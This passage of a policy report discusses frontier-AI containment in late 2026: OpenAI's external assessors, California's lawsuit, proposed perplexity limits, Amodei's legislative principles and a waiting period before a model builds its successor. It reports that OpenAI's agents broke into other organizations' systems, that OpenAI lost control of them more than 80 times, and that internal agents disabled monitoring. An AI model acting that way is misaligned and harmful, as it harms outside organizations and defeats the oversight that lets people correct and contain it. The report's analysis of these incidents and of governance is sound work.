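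METR's work is the most relevant to containment because it concerns the largest run. Goodfire is more like a specialist contractor that will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish them.

Critics compare these terms with Altman's September promise that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access." Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve the members of the research teams and choose which staff they meet. OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI in a separate matter, but the article's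 main points come from the published terms.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, makes a similar complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She says only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

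The restriction on staff is probably the most serious of these. In July, the important facts included what responders knew in June and why they let the evaluation continue. Checkpoints and source code would not show this, and employees who can speak only with the company's knowledge may not volunteer it.

The rules on publication have improved, at least for Apollo. In that summer's pilot review, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI could redact sensitive information and that the reviewers could not independently reveal that it had done so. Apollo can now explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish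 what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Both judgments seem right. The four organizations are likely to learn more than outsiders did before, but none has the authority to stop a run, and Apollo's four months would end in mid-March 2027 at the earliest. Until then, OpenAI will decide for itself whether to go ahead with any frontier run.

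### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on the day the company announced the assessors. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the case in a state court in San Francisco, accusing the company of deceiving and endangering the public. He alleges that OpenAI built and tested advanced models while knowing that its safeguards and monitoring were inadequate. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the case as the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks.

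IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of breaking California's Unfair Competition Law through misleading statements about safety and its agents' unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The state also claims that OpenAI's development and testing created a public nuisance, with potential harms that outweigh the social value of unsafe testing. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable" given the models and the testing environment OpenAI chose.

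NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. California says this is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers have found. IBTimes UK cautions that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and some may have been as small as the incident on September 20. OpenAI has separately informed more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents, but this is not a count of incidents, since one incident can affect several organizations.

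California also accuses the company of obstructing its investigation and discouraging employees from raising safety concerns. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that Bonta cites OpenAI's own reports, including one saying that agents used internally had been able to disable monitoring. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's technical reports and stronger safeguards, and said the company would keep working with the attorney general.

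The state is seeking civil penalties of up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, the return of any profits from unlawful conduct, and a court order requiring OpenAI to change how it tests and develops models. If a court counted only the 80 incidents, the penalties would total up to $200,000 per defendant, a negligible sum for a company of OpenAI's size. A court could count violations differently, but the order would matter more because it could give someone outside the company the power to enforce conditions on training, which neither the safety cases nor the assessors' agreements do.

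No court had ruled on any of this by mid-November. The case may still reveal information that OpenAI's voluntary arrangements do not. Bonta's office had served the company with an investigative subpoena in October, a month before the lawsuit made public the figure of more than 80 incidents.

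## Proposals to bind every developer, November and December 2026

A developer that stops training alone loses ground to rivals that continue, and it can't see whether they hold to the same standard. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, complained of both problems in a statement on November 30, 2026. They said that the September stop had come "at a real competitive cost" and that the company increasingly makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards.

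Even well-intentioned developers face this problem, as a simple example shows. Suppose two developers each run a 1 percent risk of causing a disaster in which each would lose 100 units. Pausing for repairs would remove a developer's own risk, but a developer that paused alone would lose 3 units of market position to its rival. If both pause, neither loses position, and each is 2 units better off because the combined risk falls from about 2 percent to zero. If only one pauses, it gains 1 unit from the lower risk but loses 3 units of market position, while its rival gains 4 units in total. Each developer therefore does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer a joint pause.

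A promise to pause together would be unstable on its own, because either developer could gain 2 units by breaking it. Someone has to be able to catch violations and impose a penalty that outweighs the gain. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty has to exceed 4 units. But if a developer lost less than 1 unit by pausing alone, pausing would be worthwhile whatever the rival did. This may be why developers were able to pause for a few weeks at a time in 2026 without any agreement.

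Three texts published in November 2026 proposed rules for every developer. On November 22, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for common limits in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Altman and Brockman adopted his proposal in their statement of November 30. The same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law for frontier developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

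| Proposal | Threshold | Safeguard required to pass it | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pachocki | A limit based on perplexity and other measurements, with no figure yet | A concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI | Developers would commit themselves; he names no enforcer |
| Altman and Brockman | Successive capability thresholds, based on perplexity and other evaluations | Evidence of sufficient safeguards, with monitorability as the focus at the first threshold | They name no enforcer |
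| Amodei | Capability thresholds, which he does not specify | Safety and security standards that match the model's abilities | Authorities with the power to block training or deployment |

### Prediction as a measure of ability

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is close to zero if the model was nearly certain of the right token, and large if it thought that token very unlikely. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss over a test text:

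perplexity = e^(average loss)

An average loss of 2.0 gives a perplexity of 7.39, and a loss of 1.9 gives 6.69. A perplexity of 7.39 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among about seven equally likely tokens.

Pachocki reports the average loss itself, under the name log-perplexity. OpenAI measures it on its internal code. The perplexities below follow from his figures.

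| Model | Average loss | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model he does not name | About 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Models still to come | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further transformative abilities, which he can't yet identify |

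Pachocki worries most about AI that improves pretraining. Mathematicians at OpenAI had spent more than a year giving its models open problems, and then many solutions came quickly after one upgrade. He thinks ideas for pretraining could conceivably come as quickly as soon as 2027, and that work on alignment and monitoring is unlikely to keep up. He therefore wants developers to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before crossing it. His example is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning.

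Developers can measure perplexity throughout pretraining, before a model has learned to use tools, while tests of hacking ability usually come later. This is an advantage for containment because a limit on perplexity could take effect before the stage of training in which models attack computers. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for such limits.

But the number doesn't correspond to any particular danger. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. A developer therefore can't work out how large a safety buffer to leave, and a limit of 0.70 would be partly a guess. Pachocki didn't propose that limit, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no first limit or date. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity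 Intelligence Metric* (2026), Reuters also found no explanation of who would verify that a developer had reached the milestone.

### Why the scores are hard to compare

Developers divide text into tokens differently, and this alone changes the score. Suppose one model reads a 1,000-byte passage as 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.80, for a total loss of 200. Another model predicts the passage equally well, with the same total loss, but reads it as only 200 tokens, so its average loss is 1.00. The first model's perplexity is 2.23 and the second's is 2.72.

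Dividing the total loss by the length of the passage solves this problem. Both models then score about 0.29 bits per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, suggested this measure when Microsoft published its own score, as Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base model had a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test text, close to that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two losses can be compared because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had permission to use OpenAI's test text.

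Other developers have neither. The choice of text also affects scores, since a model trained mainly on code will do better on a codebase than one trained mainly on books. If OpenAI published its text, rivals could train on it and improve their scores without improving their models much. A common standard would probably need an outside body to keep a test text secret and run every developer's base model on it.

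Perplexity's most serious weakness is that it misses gains from longer reasoning. A model that reasons before it answers can solve much harder problems, but the reasoning does not lower the base model's perplexity. OpenAI lists this among the measure's drawbacks. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all the progress of those years.

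A limit on perplexity alone could make containment harder, because a developer could stop pretraining just short of the limit and spend the remaining computing power on reinforcement learning. The 2026 breaches happened during reinforcement learning or in tests of hacking ability. The "other measurements" in Pachocki's proposal are therefore essential, but he doesn't say what they should be.

Equal drops in loss may also allow unequal gains in ability. Some text is unpredictable, so the loss can't reach zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. If the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's text were 0.60, a drop from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of the avoidable loss, and the next halving would require a drop of only 0.05. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in perplexity to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach this floor, so later limits would have to be closer together.

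Anthropic had not published comparable scores by early December. Mowshowitz urged it to do so but noted that rules for newly public companies might prevent this until December 14.

### Limits relative to people

In their statement, Altman and Brockman propose limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They also want developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold.

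The November statement would focus the first threshold on monitorability, because OpenAI has found that more capable models are harder to monitor. This is a sensible priority, though awkward for OpenAI, which had released Astra despite its lower monitorability. The statement sets no limit on further decline in monitorability, so a developer can't tell from it how monitorable a model has to be.

OpenAI had been more specific about enforcement earlier in the autumn. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, asked Congress for mandatory national rules based on capability, including shared standards for when development should slow or stop. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki's position that month was that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, but that only wider intervention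 could enforce formal safety standards. Neither of OpenAI's November texts specifies who should enforce the perplexity limits.

### A law that could stop a training run

Of the three proposals, only Amodei's would clearly let someone outside a company stop its training. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. His second essay proposes five principles for legislation, and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets them out in detail.

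The principles would require developers to assess risks before they start training a new frontier model, start using it internally, or release it. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models and audit developers, and independent evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's. Authorities could block training, internal use or release if the risk to society was unacceptable, and could also block a model that reached a capability threshold without matching safety and security. Developers would have to wait before using a new model to help build its successor.

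Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, notes that the power to block training would be subject to a defined administrative process. That protects companies from arbitrary decisions, but an agency that needed weeks to issue an order would be too slow to end a breach already under way, even if it could prevent a run from starting. Stopping a breach would still depend on the developer's own monitoring and switches.

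Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. Companies that complied with it would still be liable for harm they caused by failing to take reasonable care. That liability would give developers a reason to take more care than the law requires, although courts could award damages only after the harm.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a reply published on December 2, Mowshowitz supports the federal minimum and the continued liability but doubts that risk reports and audits would have "teeth". He thinks Meta or xAI could write a report that met the requirements without revealing much, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could too if they chose. He points out that Anthropic already submits one safety framework to satisfy California's law and keeps another for its own decisions.

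The plan's largest gap is that it sets no thresholds. An official who can stop a run still has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and by 2026 tests often couldn't determine that. A law could address this by requiring the developer to prove before training that its safeguards were adequate. The principle on capability standards seems to support this approach, but whoever wrote the law would have to choose who bears the burden of proof.

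### Waiting before a model builds its successor

Amodei's waiting period addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. He thinks no company should attempt this in full. He also thinks current models can't do it yet but may be able to soon.

As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Once staff have confirmed that the model is safe to use internally, they may use it for security and safety work during the wait. The proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the responsible agency could extend. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

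The wait limits how many generations of models can follow one another in a year. If building a successor takes *b* days once the wait is over, and the wait lasts *w* days, the greatest number of generations is

365 / (*b* + *w*)

If building a model takes 90 days, a 90-day wait cuts the number built each year from about four to two. If AI shortened building to ten days, the same wait would cut the number from about 36 to fewer than four, while a 14-day wait would still allow 15. The rule would therefore restrain developers most if AI research became very fast, which is the situation Amodei fears.

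At the current pace, the wait sets a developer back by much less than its full length, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. If a new model would speed up research by 10 percent, using the old one for another 90 days sets the developer back by about eight days. If the new model would double the speed, the setback is 45 days. On the 10 percent assumption, Anthropic's 14-day experiment delays its research by just over a day.

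The wait also gives people time to study the new model. Fourteen days is enough for perhaps one METR evaluation, while 90 days would be enough for a study like METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic.

The rule limits how quickly one model can follow another, but not how much more capable each one can be. It applies only once training ends, so it would not have prevented the breaches at OpenAI in July and September. Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety research, and much research on making models follow instructions also makes them more useful. If the company releases a model during the wait, outsiders could presumably use it for research that Anthropic's staff have to postpone.

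Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI called the proposed waits "too fast", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). He argued that nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Two or three generations a year could still bring very rapid change if each was a large advance, which partly supports his argument.

### Anthropic's delayed training run

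Amodei also announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. He said no particular security incident or concern had caused the delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WSOC-TV. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights. If it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, it will wait longer.

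Meanwhile, smaller research projects continue. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running models, to safety and related work, and is moving more than 100 others. It now requires its most sensitive models to be trained and run on tightly restricted computing clusters. Mynavi News reports that staff are also reviewing Anthropic's pretraining data and the environments in which models practice tasks.

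The timing is good, because it is easier to secure a model before training starts than during it. But the delay is voluntary. In February Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause, and no threshold or rule required it to stop. It can end the delay whenever it decides that its work is good enough.

WSOC-TV reports that Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial because the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months. Outsiders can do little to check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, another reply from December 2, objects that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see when training begins.

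Anthropic's share prospectus of October 26 offers some support, since it had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to protect the weights from theft. As the article acknowledges, a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Anthropic probably did postpone something. But the company first described the delay to investors as a business risk, and only later presented it to the public as a step toward pacing the frontier. Mowshowitz adds that, according to the prospectus, the call for pacing "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

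Anthropic's shares rose almost 16 percent on the day the essay appeared, with no sign that investors punished the delay. Tech Trenches cautions that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise doesn't prove that investors welcomed it.

### What existing rules allow

None of the main rules in force or about to take effect clearly lets an official halt a training run.

The EU's AI Act comes closest. Under it, the European Commission can demand that a developer reduce a serious systemic risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model that is on the market. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Developers that sign the accompanying Code of Practice agree to continue development only if they judge the risks acceptable by criteria they have set themselves. The Commission's strongest influence over training is therefore the possibility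 that it will keep the finished model out of Europe.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. This could make a promise to halt enforceable, because a developer that broke the promise would be violating its own framework. But OpenAI omitted its requirement to halt from the document it designated under this law. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a tiny sum for a company such as Anthropic, which had just raised $81 billion from investors. The state's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on older laws, under which a court could order changes in how the company trains models.

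New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also relies mainly on published frameworks and incident reports, and Illinois's SB 315 probably does too. Lehane lists SB 315 with the California and New York laws as common safeguards that other states could adopt, and mentions no power to stop training in any of them. He concedes that frontier labs "largely set their own rules for managing frontier risks".

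OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House accord of September 29. The Associated Press reported that it calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit described it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. An auditor could report that a training run was unsafe, but only the company could stop it. Altman has suggested that talks about perplexity could advance the accord's goals. Such talks would let developers agree on a limit, but would not give anyone the power to impose it.

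### The case against binding limits

Freedom Bunker reports that in September Donald Trump rejected the call for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". He argues that a country that restrains its own developers gives an advantage to developers it cannot restrain. Amodei's law would bind only American companies, and Chinese developers released powerful models throughout the year. According to the same article, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, published on November 4, came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra on one index.

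That is a serious objection to long stops but a weaker one to the measures Amodei proposes. If each new model speeds up research by 10 percent, four 90-day waits in a year would set a developer back about a month, and he puts the lead at six to 12 months. The delay would be much longer if each generation of models were far better at research than the last, and it would matter more if the lead is as small as the index suggests. Amodei would also restrict exports to try to preserve the lead, and he wants the United States to seek a safety agreement with China.

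Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the labs in September to police themselves without seeking anyone's permission or forming a cartel, according to Freedom Bunker. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped risky work that year, though no law required them to. A company can also act faster than an agency, and competitors that agree to slow down may be reducing competition as well as risk. But most of those stops followed breaches that had already affected outsiders, and they were short. Self-policing works much less well when stopping is expensive and rivals keep going.

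In August, David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, attacked an earlier plan for a federal regulator. In Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he calls it a "DMV for AI", after the American offices known for long queues for driver's licenses. He expects that models would wait for tests while China moves ahead, and that established companies would gain from rules that new ones cannot afford to follow. How far his criticism applies to Amodei's plan depends on whether developers would need approval before every training run or could continue unless an authority intervened.

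Other critics focus on who would run the system. Hot Air argued on December 1 that the evaluators would come from organizations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down. These are good reasons for strict conflict-of-interest rules, a public record of decisions and a right of appeal, but they don't show that companies should remain the only judges of their own training runs.

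The proposals also drew criticism for being too weak. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that case-by-case regulation will fail because neither scientists nor officials can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be. They fear that companies would continue as before, but with official approval. A bill introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go further, permanently banning AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pausing advanced development until comprehensive federal rules exist.

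The prospects for legislation may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. A bill could still face resistance from the White House, Stanton reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026).

Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. According to Common Dreams, he observed that the only federal bill the company's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and allowed the government to block dangerous models only when they posed an imminent catastrophic threat. Amodei says that passing as many of his principles as possible will be one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests testing this by writing the strong bill the essay describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly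 whether it supports the bill.
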